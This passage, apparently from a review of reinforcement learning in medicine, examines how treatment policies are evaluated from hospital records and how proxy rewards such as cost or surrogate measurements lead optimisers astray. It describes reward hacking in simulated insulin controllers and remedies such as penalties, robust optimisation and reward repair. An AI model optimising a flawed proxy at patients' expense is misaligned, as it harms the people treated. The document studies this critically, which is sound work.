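Among Sun and Tang's candidate policies, scores were close to 100 when the effective sample size was small and fell as it grew. This is expected when 94% of patients survive, because an estimate based on a handful of patients will usually be based on survivors. A researcher who trains hundreds of policies and keeps the one with the highest score will therefore tend to pick one supported by very little evidence. Sun and Tang required a minimum effective sample size, though they chose the cut-offs by hand. On the test records, nine of the 16 policies from one of their two training methods still fell below the cut-off.

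### The estimate depends on the reward

In the three-patient example, the weights depend only on the treatments. The reward function affects only the returns, so the same calculation can be run with any reward function. Suppose the designers had scored hours at the target blood pressure instead of survival, and patients A, B and C had 40, 70 and 10 hours. The doctors' average would be 40 and the new policy's estimate would be 43.75, so the new policy would still score higher than the doctors. But patient B, who died, would have the highest score of the three.

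A million more records would make that estimate more precise, but it would still be an estimate of hours at the target pressure. Like every other method that estimates the return, off-policy evaluation can show that a policy scores well on a reward but not that the reward is right, however much data it uses.

Researchers can partly avoid this problem by judging the policy on an outcome that they trust more than the reward. For example, they could score both of Drudi and colleagues' policies on survival alone, as the previous section suggested. Survival can be useful for comparing two finished policies even when a single number at the end of care is too sparse to serve as the reward a program learns from. The comparison would not cover anything that survival leaves out, such as how patients feel.

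### Random policies that beat trained ones

An easy way to test an evaluation is to use it to score a policy that can't be any good. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, did this in more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on sepsis records from a Boston hospital. They varied the reward and the evaluation method, and compared trained policies with simple baselines, including policies that chose doses at random. The random policies beat the trained ones in some of the experiments.

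High scores for random vasopressor doses probably mean that some combinations of reward and evaluation method don't separate good treatment from bad, rather than that random doses are good for patients. If so, a high score for a trained policy is also weak evidence that the policy is good. Many published studies omit the comparison with random treatment, so readers can't tell whether their evaluations have the same problem.

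Luo and colleagues also found that researchers evaluate their policies in different ways. Some use weighted importance sampling. Others train a model to predict the return from each state and treatment. This method can use data from patients who match only in part, but it depends on the model being accurate. A third group combines the two methods. The studies also use different rewards, so a score of 80 in one paper and 60 in another may not show which policy is better.

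### Scoring one policy under several rewards

The Dutch study of ventilator settings described in the first section used a method called cross off-policy evaluation. The researchers didn't know how to weigh the intermediate reward for gas exchange against the terminal reward, so they trained policies with six weights (0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8). They also scored each promising policy under the other five weights.

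Suppose the weight multiplies the gas-exchange part, and a policy scores 4 points better than the doctors on gas exchange but 2 points worse on the terminal part. At a weight of 8, the policy's total is 30 points higher than the doctors'. At 0.5 the totals are equal, and at 0.25 the policy's is 1 point lower. A researcher who used only the weight of 8 would not notice the worse outcomes.

The team trained 69,120 models and took two policies from each, one unrestricted and one that could change the ventilator pressure or the oxygen by only one level at a time. Of these 138,240 policies, 17,182 did well in the first evaluation. Only 9,635 of those, or 56%, also did well when the weights changed.

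That is a high failure rate among policies that most studies would have reported as successes, so the check is worth running. But a policy can pass it and still be bad. All six rewards contain the same components, including a shorter stay in intensive care as a substitute for quality of life. If a policy shortens stays by sending patients out too early, changing the weights may not reveal the problem. The test set was also small (30% of 1,118 admissions, or about 335), so the best of 138,240 policies could easily have scored well by chance. Scoring the same patients under five more rewards doesn't remove the effect of chance, because a patient who happened to do well on one component probably did well on the others.

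### Using only rewards that the records can test

In *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation*, Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez (2019) ask which rewards lead to policies that can be evaluated from existing records, rather than choosing a reward first and then trying to evaluate the resulting policy. They write the reward as a weighted sum of features of the patient's state, and call a set of weights *admissible* if it meets two conditions.

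The first is that the learned policy's value must stay close to the value of past care under the same reward:

(value of past care) / (1 + ε) ≤ value of new policy ≤ (value of past care) / (1 − ε)

If past care has a value of 60 and ε is 0.25, the new policy's value must lie between 48 and 80. The upper limit rejects policies that score too well. Prasad and colleagues reason that doctors are biased but mostly sensible, so a policy that departs far from past care probably does so because the designer left something out of the reward.

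The second condition is that the lower confidence bound on the policy's value must be at least (1 − Δ) times the estimate. If the estimate is 70 and Δ is 0.2, the bound must be at least 56. A policy with a lower bound of 40 would fail, and so would the reward that produced it. (One of the printed formulas for this condition has the inequality reversed.) When a designer's reward fails either condition, the method searches for the closest weights that satisfy both.

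Prasad and colleagues illustrate the first condition with a simulated agent that has to reach the top right corner of a map. About half of the candidate weights were admissible under a loose limit, and only the true weights were admissible under a tight one. This is encouraging, but the recorded behaviour came from an agent that mostly followed the true reward. They also applied the method to taking patients off ventilators, where nobody knows the true reward.

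The method is good at catching a missing term, but it is biased towards current practice. If doctors have a harmful habit, a reward that favours it can easily pass, since the records contain plenty of patients to evaluate it on. A correct reward that favours a rarely used treatment may fail because almost nobody received that treatment. An inadmissible reward may therefore be good, even though the records can't support using it yet. The first condition also compares total values rather than treatments, so a policy could treat patients quite differently from their doctors and still pass if the totals are close.

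### The vasopressin study

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS; Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, JAMA, 2025) reports one of the most thorough evaluations of a learned treatment rule. It covers patients with septic shock who are already on noradrenaline and may need a second drug, vasopressin. International guidelines suggest adding vasopressin when blood pressure stays low, but there is little trial evidence on exactly when to add it.

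Each hour, the program decided whether to start vasopressin. Its reward combined death in hospital with changes in lactate, blood pressure, SOFA score and noradrenaline dose, each multiplied by a fixed coefficient. The study used records of 14,453 patients. The researchers trained the program on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals, and tested it on another 628 from the same hospitals and 10,217 from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States. In those other hospitals, the rule and the doctors compared as follows:

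| | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time after shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median noradrenaline dose at the start (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median SOFA score at the start | 9 | 7 |

Weighted importance sampling put the rule an estimated 31 points ahead of the doctors, with a 95% confidence interval from 15 to 52. Among the 628 Californian patients, the estimated lead was 15 points, with an interval from −48 to 129, which illustrates how imprecise this method is with only a few hundred patients.

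The rule also did better on each part of the reward separately, but improvements in some of those parts are poor evidence of better health. Vasopressin raises blood pressure, which allows doctors to reduce noradrenaline. The SOFA score counts noradrenaline but not vasopressin, so replacing some of one drug with the other can improve blood pressure, SOFA and the noradrenaline dose even if the patient is no better off. The reward has no separate term for vasopressin's own harms, such as reduced blood flow to the fingers and gut. By Prasad and colleagues' reasoning, designers should look for a missing term like this when a rule recommends treating 87% of patients and doctors treated 31%.

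Patient deaths are better evidence. Kalimouttou and colleagues compared hours in which the doctors' choice matched the rule with hours in which it didn't. After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, the odds of death in hospital were 19% lower when the choice matched (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

This is an association, because nobody assigned patients to follow the rule. The researchers note that a hospital that starts vasopressin early may also watch its patients more closely. The records left out the source of the infection and how quickly doctors dealt with it, for example by draining an abscess, and both could affect treatment and survival. Exact agreement with the rule was also uncommon. Of the 2,362 patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin and who received it at some point, only 338 (14%) started it in the recommended hour.

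The association also depended on analytic choices unrelated to the patients. It was no longer statistically significant when the researchers weighted every part of the reward equally, or when they used two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps. With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, the odds ratio was 0.91 (interval 0.79 to 1.11). When they added information about the hospital and the intensive-care unit in the Pennsylvania data, it was 0.87 (interval 0.75 to 1.01). That last result is consistent with no effect, although the researchers describe it as consistent with the main result. These findings don't prove that the rule doesn't work, but the main result depends on one set of reward weights, and preferring those weights to equal ones is a matter of judgement.

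### How much hidden bias would it take?

Kalimouttou and colleagues report an E-value of 1.46 for the association with mortality. The E-value measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be linked to both treatment and death to explain the whole result. For a common outcome such as death in septic shock, the usual calculation starts with the square root of 1/0.81, which is 1.11:

E-value = 1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11) = 1.46

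So a hidden factor could produce the whole association if patients with it were 1.46 times as likely to receive matching care, and patients without it were 1.46 times as likely to die. The same formula applied to the upper confidence limit, 0.91, gives about 1.27, and a factor of that strength would be enough to make the interval include no effect. Those are modest numbers for a disease in which about 40% of the patients died. (The paper describes a hidden factor that increases both matching care and mortality. Such a factor would hide a benefit. To create a false one, it would have to make matching care more likely and death less likely, or the reverse.)

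Researchers can also run a negative control, which is a test that should find nothing. In one version, they shuffle the labels that the reward is learned from and repeat the whole analysis. If the shuffled reward still tracks patients' outcomes, something other than the labels must be responsible. The reward learned from discharge summaries passed this test, with correlations close to zero after shuffling. Passing shows only that the labels carry information, so they could still be biased.

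OVISS used two other negative controls. The first replaced death with a meaningless outcome, whether death occurred in an odd or even hour, and gave an odds ratio of 1.17 (0.94 to 1.44). The second replaced the learned rule with "always start vasopressin two hours after shock begins" and gave an odds ratio of 1.10 (0.94 to 1.30). Neither association was significant, as the researchers had hoped.

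The odd-and-even test probably can't detect the most worrying kind of bias. Severe illness makes death more likely in odd and even hours alike, so the test could show no bias even if the sickest patients had received quite different care. The two-hour rule is a more realistic comparison but a strange negative control, because if earlier vasopressin saves lives, starting it at two hours might also help.

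Kalimouttou and colleagues call for randomised trials before anyone uses the rule at the bedside. That seems right, and the study makes a reasonable case for running them.

### Mistimed records

An evaluation can also go wrong because of how researchers divide time. Most sepsis studies group each patient's record into four-hour steps, average the measurements in each step to get the state, and add up the treatments to get the action. Here is one morning for a patient in shock:

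| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:30 | Mean blood pressure 60 |
| 09:00 | Mean blood pressure 54 |
| 09:15 | Doctor starts noradrenaline |
| 10:00 | Mean blood pressure 72 |
| 11:30 | Mean blood pressure 78 |

If the step runs from 08:00 to 12:00, the average pressure is 66 and the recorded action is noradrenaline. The program learns that the doctor started the drug at a pressure of 66, just above the usual target, when the doctor had seen 54. Two of the four readings came after the drug had started to work, so the state includes part of the treatment's effect. At the bedside, the program would have to choose a treatment before those two readings existed.

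Luo and colleagues removed an even more direct leak from their sepsis data. The measurements describing the patient's state included the fluid given in the current four-hour period, which was part of the action the program was supposed to choose.

The usual correction is to pair the measurements from one step with the treatment in the next. Sun and Tang do this, so their program never uses a measurement from after the decision. But this causes a different problem when doctors react quickly. Suppose the same patient's pressure averaged 75 between 04:00 and 08:00. The corrected data pair that 75 with the noradrenaline, and the next state is the average of 66. It looks as if the doctor gave a drug for low blood pressure to a patient who didn't need it, and the pressure fell as a result.

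Frost and colleagues measured how often grouping data into time steps reverses the apparent order of events, using intensive-care patients on insulin infusions. They identified each glucose reading that came just before a change in the insulin rate. When both fell in the same time step, grouping reversed their apparent order in over 70% of cases, and longer steps made the problem worse. Averaging also hid many episodes of dangerously high or low glucose.

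They then tested the consequences on 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes, where they could compare each estimate with what happened in the simulator. They trained three algorithms on the original records, which had irregular gaps between decisions, and on versions with regular time steps. Every program trained on four-hour steps did worse than the simulated clinician whose records it had learned from. Some did up to 60% worse than programs trained on the original records.

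The off-policy estimates did not reveal this problem, because with two-hour and four-hour steps they predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the programs achieved. With the original timing, they were fairly accurate for the two algorithms designed to improve on the clinician. The reward was the same throughout (the Magni risk curve described earlier, with extra penalties for extreme glucose), so the errors came from the timing, not the reward.

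Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the natural gaps between decisions and using a version of the Markov decision process that allows for them. Their simulation may exaggerate the damage, because its gaps were random, whereas doctors check sicker patients more often. It also had far fewer measurements than a hospital record, so averaging may have removed a larger share of the useful information. Even so, 43 of the 50 studies they reviewed had regrouped their data in this way.

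### Asking clinicians to inspect the policy

Clinicians can judge a policy without using its reward, so their inspection usefully complements the numerical checks. In the Dutch ventilation study, one model had passed both rounds of evaluation with a score in the top tenth. When the researchers examined the values it assigned to each setting, they found a bias against one combination of moderately high pressure and very high oxygen. Its recommendations looked reasonable on the whole, but the researchers thought the bias could rule it out for clinical use.

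The same team proposed showing doctors the difference in value between the program's choice and their own, and alerting them when that difference changes suddenly. This could help doctors find cases to review. But both values come from the learned reward, so a large difference may mean that the doctor missed something or that the reward leaves something out.

Inspection works better when reviewers have specific questions. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) argues that standard performance measures assess only how well a policy imitates past behaviour, and uses counterfactual clinical audits. A counterfactual test changes one fact and runs the program again. For example, a reviewer could raise the lactate value in a test case and see whether the vasopressor dose rises or falls. If it falls, the policy needs a closer look, because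 rising lactate usually means shock is getting worse.

Reviewers are less reliable when a policy is unfamiliar but not obviously wrong. Sun and Tang's policies distributed treatments quite differently from the doctors, but on four-hour test records the estimated survival for one group of these policies was within a percentage point of the doctors'. A clinician might reasonably reject such a policy because it changes a great deal for a tiny estimated gain. The vasopressin rule, which starts the drug in 87% of patients, is harder to judge. It could be a mistake caused by the reward or better care than doctors now give, and an experienced doctor can't tell which just from finding it surprising.

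## What happens when a system optimises a cost or a substitute for health?

Old records can't show what happens when a program fully pursues a flawed reward, because nobody treated patients that way. A simulator can. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, trained programs to give insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, choosing a dose every five minutes for 20 days. The proxy reward favoured low treatment costs. The researchers then scored each program on a true reward, the health risk from the patient's glucose levels. Scores are in thousands, and closer to zero is better:

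| Controller | Score on glucose risk |
|---|---|
| Baseline controller | −72.6 |
| Trained on cost | −599.0 |
| Trained on cost, with the best penalty for departing from the baseline | −47.6 |
| Trained on glucose risk | −43.4 |

The baseline imitates a standard automatic insulin controller. Training on cost made the score about eight times worse than the baseline's. If the scores are plain sums of the Magni risk over 5,760 readings, the baseline averages about 13 per reading and the cost-trained program about 104. A steady glucose of about 640 mg/dL would also average 104, and a real patient at that level would need emergency treatment.

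The third program also trained on cost, but a penalty kept it close to the baseline. It achieved about 86% of the improvement from training directly on glucose risk.

### Why a plausible proxy fails

Cost isn't an absurd stand-in for health. Patients whose glucose is under control seldom need a hospital, so good care and low bills often go together. Here are four invented situations, with the cost and glucose risk of an hour in each:

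| Situation | Cost | Glucose risk |
|---|---|---|
| Steady glucose | $1 | 2 |
| High glucose after a large meal | $2 | 12 |
| Dangerous low, with some chance of a hospital visit | $20 | 50 |
| Several days without insulin | $0 | 95 |

Ordinary care produces the first three, in which cost and risk rise together. It almost never produces the fourth, so the fourth has little effect on the correlation between cost and risk. But the fourth is the cheapest, so a program that minimises cost will move towards it.

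Laidlaw and colleagues build their definition of reward hacking on this pattern. A proxy counts as *correlated* if, over the states and actions that occur under a baseline policy,

r = average of [(proxy − its mean) / its standard deviation] × [(true reward − its mean) / its standard deviation]

is above zero. Reward hacking then means, as in the first section, doing worse than the baseline policy on the true reward. The cost-trained program qualifies, because −599.0 is below −72.6. A program that scored −60 wouldn't, although it would fall well short of the best possible.

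The correlation requirement rules out proxies that nobody would sensibly choose, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. It also allows a proxy to be completely wrong about situations the baseline policy never reaches. That makes it more realistic than an earlier definition, which classed a proxy as safe only if it was the true reward on a different scale.

### Whose objective is the true one?

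The insulin test comes from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, in which Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) set it up the other way round, with glucose risk as the proxy and the expected cost to a patient who struggles to pay for treatment as the true reward. They priced an emergency visit for low glucose at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units. Larger neural networks reduced the risk of low glucose more than smaller ones but used more insulin, and the extra insulin cost more than the avoided visits saved.

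A diabetes doctor might call that result good care. Whether it counts as reward hacking depends on whose objective the researchers label "true", and they can't settle that choice by running the simulator.

The prices may also help explain why a cost reward can go so wrong. Giving less insulin reduces spending on insulin and makes low glucose rarer. If the reward includes only the costs of insulin and low-glucose visits, it favours giving less insulin and has no penalty for high glucose.

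Pan and colleagues tested nine flawed proxies across traffic control, pandemic policy, a video game and insulin dosing. Optimising five of them lowered the true reward. More capable programs generally scored higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward, even where the two were positively correlated. Finding that a proxy tracks health well in old records is therefore evidence about past care, but not about what will happen when a strong optimiser maximises the proxy.

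### Why limiting the doses failed

An obvious precaution is to keep the program's behaviour close to the baseline controller's. Laidlaw and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. One penalised the program for choosing different doses from the controller in the same situation. The other penalised it for differing from the controller in how often it reached each situation and gave each dose there.

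| What the penalty compares | Score with one measure of difference (χ²) | Score with another (KL) |
|---|---|---|
| Doses | −74.8 | −73.4 |
| Situations reached | −54.7 | −58.4 |
| Situations reached and doses given there | −47.6 | −48.9 |

The baseline scored −72.6, so limiting the doses prevented the disaster but produced no improvement. Small differences in dose add up. A program that gives 0.05 units less than the baseline every five minutes looks almost identical at any one decision, but over a day it gives 14.4 units less, and many adults with type 1 diabetes use about 40 units a day. The patient's glucose would drift far outside the healthy range while every dose stayed close to normal. A penalty on the situations reached would increase as the glucose drifted.

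In the traffic simulator, limiting the system's actions worked nearly as well as limiting the situations it reached. Limiting actions is a poor safeguard mainly when small changes accumulate, as they do with insulin and probably with fluids, steroids and sedatives.

### A guarantee and its limits

Laidlaw and colleagues also proved a lower bound on how well a new policy does:

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

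Both gains are relative to the baseline policy and in standard deviations. χ² measures how much the new policy changes the frequency of each combination of situation and dose:

χ² = sum of (new frequency)² / (baseline frequency) − 1

This example ignores doses and uses three glucose bands to keep the arithmetic short. Suppose the baseline keeps a patient in range 70% of the time, high 28% and very high 2%, and a new policy changes this to 50%, 30% and 20%. Then χ² is 0.36 + 0.32 + 2.00 − 1, or about 1.68, and most of it comes from the very high band. If r is 0.8 and the proxy reward rises by one standard deviation, the true reward must rise by at least 0.28. If the new policy instead leads to 40% in range, 20% high and 40% very high, χ² is about 7.4 and the bound falls to −0.79. The true reward might still rise, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

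The theorem doesn't apply if the new policy reaches a situation that never occurs under the baseline. Using it also requires a value for r, which nobody can calculate without knowing the true reward.

Someone has to choose the strength of the penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues tried seven strengths for their best insulin method, and only three beat the baseline controller. The weakest penalty scored −164.0 and the strongest −113.3. A very strong penalty should have kept the program near the baseline, so the second score probably reflects errors in estimating χ². The researchers picked the best strength, which scored −47.6, by looking at the true reward. A hospital couldn't do that, so it might not find that setting.

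### Training for the worst plausible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, try to remove that dependence. They consider every reward function that has a correlation of r with the proxy under the baseline policy, and train the program to do as well as possible on whichever of these would score it lowest. This worst case has an exact formula, which gives another lower bound on the true gain:

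r × (gain in proxy reward) − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (gain in proxy reward)²)

In the first example above, it guarantees 0.31 instead of 0.28, so the mathematical advantage there is small.

The method still needs a value for r. Liu and colleagues tried several and kept the one that gave the best worst-case score, which was 0.9 for insulin. Choosing r this way doesn't require knowing the true reward, so a hospital could do the same. They report better worst-case scores than the earlier method across their test environments, and competitive scores on the true reward. Some advantage on the worst-case score is unsurprising, because they trained their programs to maximise it.

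Both methods use a second neural network to estimate how unusual each situation is. Liu and colleagues trained theirs for longer, which also accounted for part of the improvement. When they gave the older method the same extra training, its worst-case performance improved too.

In the insulin test, that network flagged no situations as absent from the baseline. Liu and colleagues say this might mean that it can't recognise rare events. Recognising them matters more in medicine than in most fields, because the situations that a safe controller almost never reaches are often fatal.

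### Repairing the reward

A penalty for straying leaves the bad reward in place. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, propose correcting it with a method called preference-based reward repair, or PBRR:

repaired reward = proxy reward + learned correction

In each round, the program trains on the current reward, and a judge compares its courses of treatment with those of a reference policy. A neural network then learns the correction by keeping this total small:

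disagreement with the judge + λ₁ × (corrections to pairs that the proxy ranked correctly) + λ₂ × (corrections to the better course in pairs that it ranked wrongly)

Suppose the proxy gives a cheap course of treatment −10 and a more expensive one −20, but the judge prefers the expensive one. The network could raise the expensive course's score or lower the cheap one's. The λ₂ term discourages the increase, so the network mostly lowers the cheap course's score. The term is based on the assumption that hacking usually starts where a reward gives too much credit. The insulin proxy doesn't fit this assumption well, since it also gives good treatment too little credit when it is expensive, but the method still worked.

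On insulin, PBRR's policies beat the reference policy, policies trained on a reward learned from comparisons alone, and policies trained on cost with a penalty like the one Laidlaw and colleagues use. The reference policy was weaker in this study because it imitated only a handful of demonstrations, and staying close to a weak policy limits how well a new one can perform.

In these tests, the researchers used a formula to generate each preference from the true reward, with some random error. The preferences were therefore based on the same reward that the method was supposed to discover. Each round of the insulin test used 1,521 comparisons, and each comparison covered stretches of up to 1,920 readings, or nearly a week. A doctor who took one minute per comparison would need about 25 hours for each round, and might not judge a week of glucose readings consistently.

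The researchers also found that when they trained a new program on the repaired insulin reward for much longer than they had during the repair, its performance eventually fell. They recommend using the same amount of training as before. This is workable, but it suggests that the comparisons had corrected only the faults the program had found so far. A hospital that later bought faster computers and retrained its system for longer could bring the problem back without changing the reward.

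### Asking a language model for the reward

A language model can also write the reward from a description of the goal. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, tested this with Gemini 3 on the same insulin simulator, treating glucose risk and cost (which also includes the risk of death) as two alternative true rewards. They compared this approach with a method in which the model proposes a few measurable features, judges pairs of imagined outcomes, and learns weights from those judgements.

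The scores are rank correlations with the true reward over 500 courses of treatment, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship:

| Method | Glucose risk | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes the reward, no description of the goal | 0.16 | −0.20 |
| Model writes the reward, realistic description | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| Model writes the reward, very detailed description | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Model judges pairs, realistic description | 0.85 | 0.89 |
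| Model judges pairs, very detailed description | 0.84 | 0.95 |

A score of 0.85 means the two rewards rank about 92% of pairs in the same order, and 0.27 means about 64%. The results for written rewards varied a lot between the three runs, but the gap on glucose risk is large. Even a detailed description of the health goal hardly helped the model write a good formula for it, though the same model could use that description to judge examples.

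The researchers didn't train insulin controllers on these rewards, because training takes a lot of compute. The 500 courses came from programs at various stages of training to maximise the true reward. Good agreement on those courses is encouraging, but a program trained on the new reward could reach situations that none of the courses contain.

### What the simulator can't tell us

The insulin experiments show that a proxy can track health under ordinary care and still lead to terrible treatment. Laidlaw and colleagues adjusted the training settings partly to make sure that reward hacking would occur, so that they could test remedies. That was reasonable for their purpose, but it means the failure rate can't be used to estimate how often this would happen in practice.

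The proxy was also unusually bad. It's hard to imagine a hospital approving an insulin controller trained on cost alone. The program could also try anything on a simulated patient, while most clinical programs learn from old records and use algorithms that favour treatments doctors have often given. Those algorithms probably reduce the danger, but they limit doses more directly than they limit the situations patients reach, and limiting doses was the weaker safeguard here.

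The more realistic risk is a reward with several terms that gives slightly too much weight to cost or another substitute for health. The damage would be smaller and much harder to notice.

### Spending as a measure of need

This has happened in ordinary care, with software that predicts rather than plans. Many American hospitals and insurers give extra help, such as a dedicated nurse, to patients with complex needs, and use software to find those patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied one widely used product at a large teaching hospital. The product ranked patients by the predicted cost of their care in the following year.

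The software predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. They therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the cut-off above which the hospital automatically considered patients for extra help, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8.

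Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the cut-off. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that their share would have been 46.5% if the software had ranked equally sick patients equally. They also trained their own predictors on the hospital's data. Predicting the number of active chronic conditions instead of cost raised the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group from 14.1% to 26.7%.

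The developer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. Among patients with the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The developer and the researchers then tried a score that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. In October 2019, regulators in New York asked UnitedHealth Group, the developer's parent company, to stop using the software unless the company could show that the software didn't discriminate.

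Laidlaw and colleagues cite this study as an example of real harm from reward hacking. The study clearly shows harm from a bad proxy, but it may not meet their definition of reward hacking, which requires worse results than a baseline policy. The study mainly compared the software with better ways of ranking patients, not with how the hospital chose patients before it had the software.

A treatment-planning program that loses points for spending could do more damage than the ranking software. The ranking software offered more help to patients whose care was likely to be expensive, whereas this program would score well when a patient couldn't get to a doctor, because little would be spent on their care.

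### Drugs that improved the measurement

Clinical measurements can also be poor substitutes for health, though they seem safer than money because they describe the patient's body. Drug researchers call a measurement that stands in for how patients feel or how long they live a *surrogate endpoint*, and they have decades of experience with unreliable ones.

After a heart attack, patients with many extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. By the 1980s, doctors were widely prescribing drugs that suppressed the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives. It randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo only after a drug had suppressed their extra beats, so by that measure the treatment had already worked. The 1991 report on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, gave these results after an average of ten months:

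| | Patients | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 755 | 63 (8.3%) |
| Placebo | 743 | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs caused about 48 extra deaths per 1,000 patients, yet a reward of −1 for each extra heartbeat would have strongly favoured them. This resembles the insulin experiment. Among patients who weren't taking the drugs, those with more extra beats were more likely to die. But suppressing the beats didn't remove whatever made those patients vulnerable, and the drugs could also cause dangerous rhythms.

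The ACCORD trial, published in 2008, tested intensive lowering of blood sugar in 10,251 people with type 2 diabetes and a high risk of heart disease. One group aimed for an HbA1c below 6%, and the other for 7% to 7.9%. The intensive group reached a median of 6.4% and the other group 7.5%, but 257 patients died in the intensive group, compared with 203 in the other. The researchers stopped the intensive treatment early, after an average of 3.5 years. Low blood sugar that needed medical help was also three times as common in the intensive group (10.5% against 3.5%). Some of the diabetes reward functions described earlier still give higher rewards for lowering HbA1c at levels like these.

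The harm in ACCORD may have come from aggressive treatment with several drugs in patients who didn't respond, rather than from lower blood sugar itself. A later analysis found that, within the intensive group, the risk of death was higher in patients whose HbA1c stayed high despite treatment. The intensive group also had fewer non-fatal heart attacks than the standard group. A reward based only on HbA1c would encourage such treatment, because the system could always increase its reward by lowering HbA1c in a patient who remains above the target.

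Some surrogates are much better than extra heartbeats. Across large collections of trials, lowering systolic blood pressure by 10 mmHg reduced deaths by about 13%, and lowering LDL cholesterol by 1 mmol/L with statins reduced them by about 10%. Waiting for deaths in every study would also delay useful drugs by years. The failure of extra heartbeats as a surrogate is a poor reason to exclude blood pressure from a reward function.

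A surrogate that predicts health under the treatments researchers have tested may not do so under a different treatment. Torcetrapib, an experimental heart drug, lowered LDL cholesterol by about 25% and raised HDL, the "good" cholesterol, by about 72%. In a trial of some 15,000 patients, published in 2007, 93 people on the drug died, compared with 59 in the comparison group. The drug also raised blood pressure, which a reward based only on cholesterol would not include.

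This suggests a stricter test than correlation for any measurement in a reward. Designers should ask whether treatments that improved the measurement also improved patients' lives in randomised trials, and whether those trials covered the drugs and doses the program can choose. A program that can combine drugs or exceed the usual doses may quickly move beyond the treatments for which there is evidence to support using the measurement.

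### When survival is the only goal

A designer who distrusts all these substitutes might reward survival alone, but that reward treats all survivors alike.

A trial of surgery for severe head injury shows how much this can matter. RESCUEicp, published in 2016, compared removing part of the skull to relieve pressure on the brain with continued medical treatment. These were the outcomes after six months:

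| Outcome | Surgery | Medical treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Died | 26.9% | 48.9% |
| Vegetative state | 8.5% | 2.1% |
| Dependent on others for care | 21.9% | 14.4% |
| Independent at home, but not outside it | 15.4% | 8.0% |
| Moderate disability or good recovery | 27.4% | 26.6% |

With +100 for survival and −100 for death, surgery scores 46.2 and medical treatment 2.2. If only the outcomes in the last row count as success, the scores are almost equal, at −45.2 and −46.8. Nearly all the extra survivors had severe disabilities or were in a vegetative state. Many people would still choose the operation, and results after a year were somewhat more favourable to it. Others would refuse it, for reasons that a survival-only reward leaves out.

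The same reward also includes no penalty for treatment. If another week on a ventilator raises a patient's chance of survival from 4% to 5%, the expected reward rises by 2, so the program will recommend the extra week for every such patient. It will do so even when the estimated gain is an error, which is likely when it picks the highest of 25 uncertain estimates.

Discounting can add an incentive to postpone death. With a discount factor of 0.99 and four-hour steps, a death now scores −100, but the same death ten days later scores about −55. Keeping a dying patient on life support for those ten days therefore raises the score by 45 points, about as much as increasing the chance of immediate survival by 22 percentage points. Most sepsis programs use only 72 hours of records, which limits the gain to about 17 points. A designer can remove the incentive by not discounting the penalty for death.

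These incentives don't always lead to more treatment. The sepsis policy in the first section withheld treatment from the sickest patients because of misleading patterns in the records. The AI Clinician, which was rewarded only for survival, recommended more vasopressor and less fluid on average than the doctors gave. Those averages don't show whether it was overtreating.

End-of-life decisions make the records still harder to use. When doctors and families stop life support, drug doses fall and the patient usually dies soon afterwards. If the program's data doesn't include the decision, it shows only low doses followed by a penalty of 100, and the program may learn to keep treating. Komorowski and colleagues left out patients whose treatment had apparently been withdrawn. This avoids the false lesson but also leaves the program with no examples of doctors and families deciding to stop.

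## What has happened when such systems were used with real patients?

Researchers can only estimate from old records and simulators how a program would treat people. A few research teams have tested a program's choices on real patients. Most of these studies were small, and they either involved low-risk decisions or left a doctor in charge of every dose.

### A reward for brushing teeth

Oralytics is a phone app for people at risk of dental disease. Twice a day, a program decides whether to send a message encouraging the person to brush well, and an electric toothbrush records the brushing. Its trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 and enrolled 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles. Each took part for 70 days, so the program had 140 decisions to make per person.

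Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, define the reward as brushing quality minus a cost for sending a prompt:

quality = seconds of brushing − seconds of pressing too hard, up to a maximum of 180

cost of a prompt = ξ₁ × (1 if recent quality is above 111 and recent prompting is above 0.5, otherwise 0) + ξ₂ × (1 if recent prompting is above 0.8, otherwise 0)

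Recent quality and recent prompting are averages over the last 14 decisions (one week), with more recent decisions counting more. A value of 0.5 for prompting means the person got a message about half the time.

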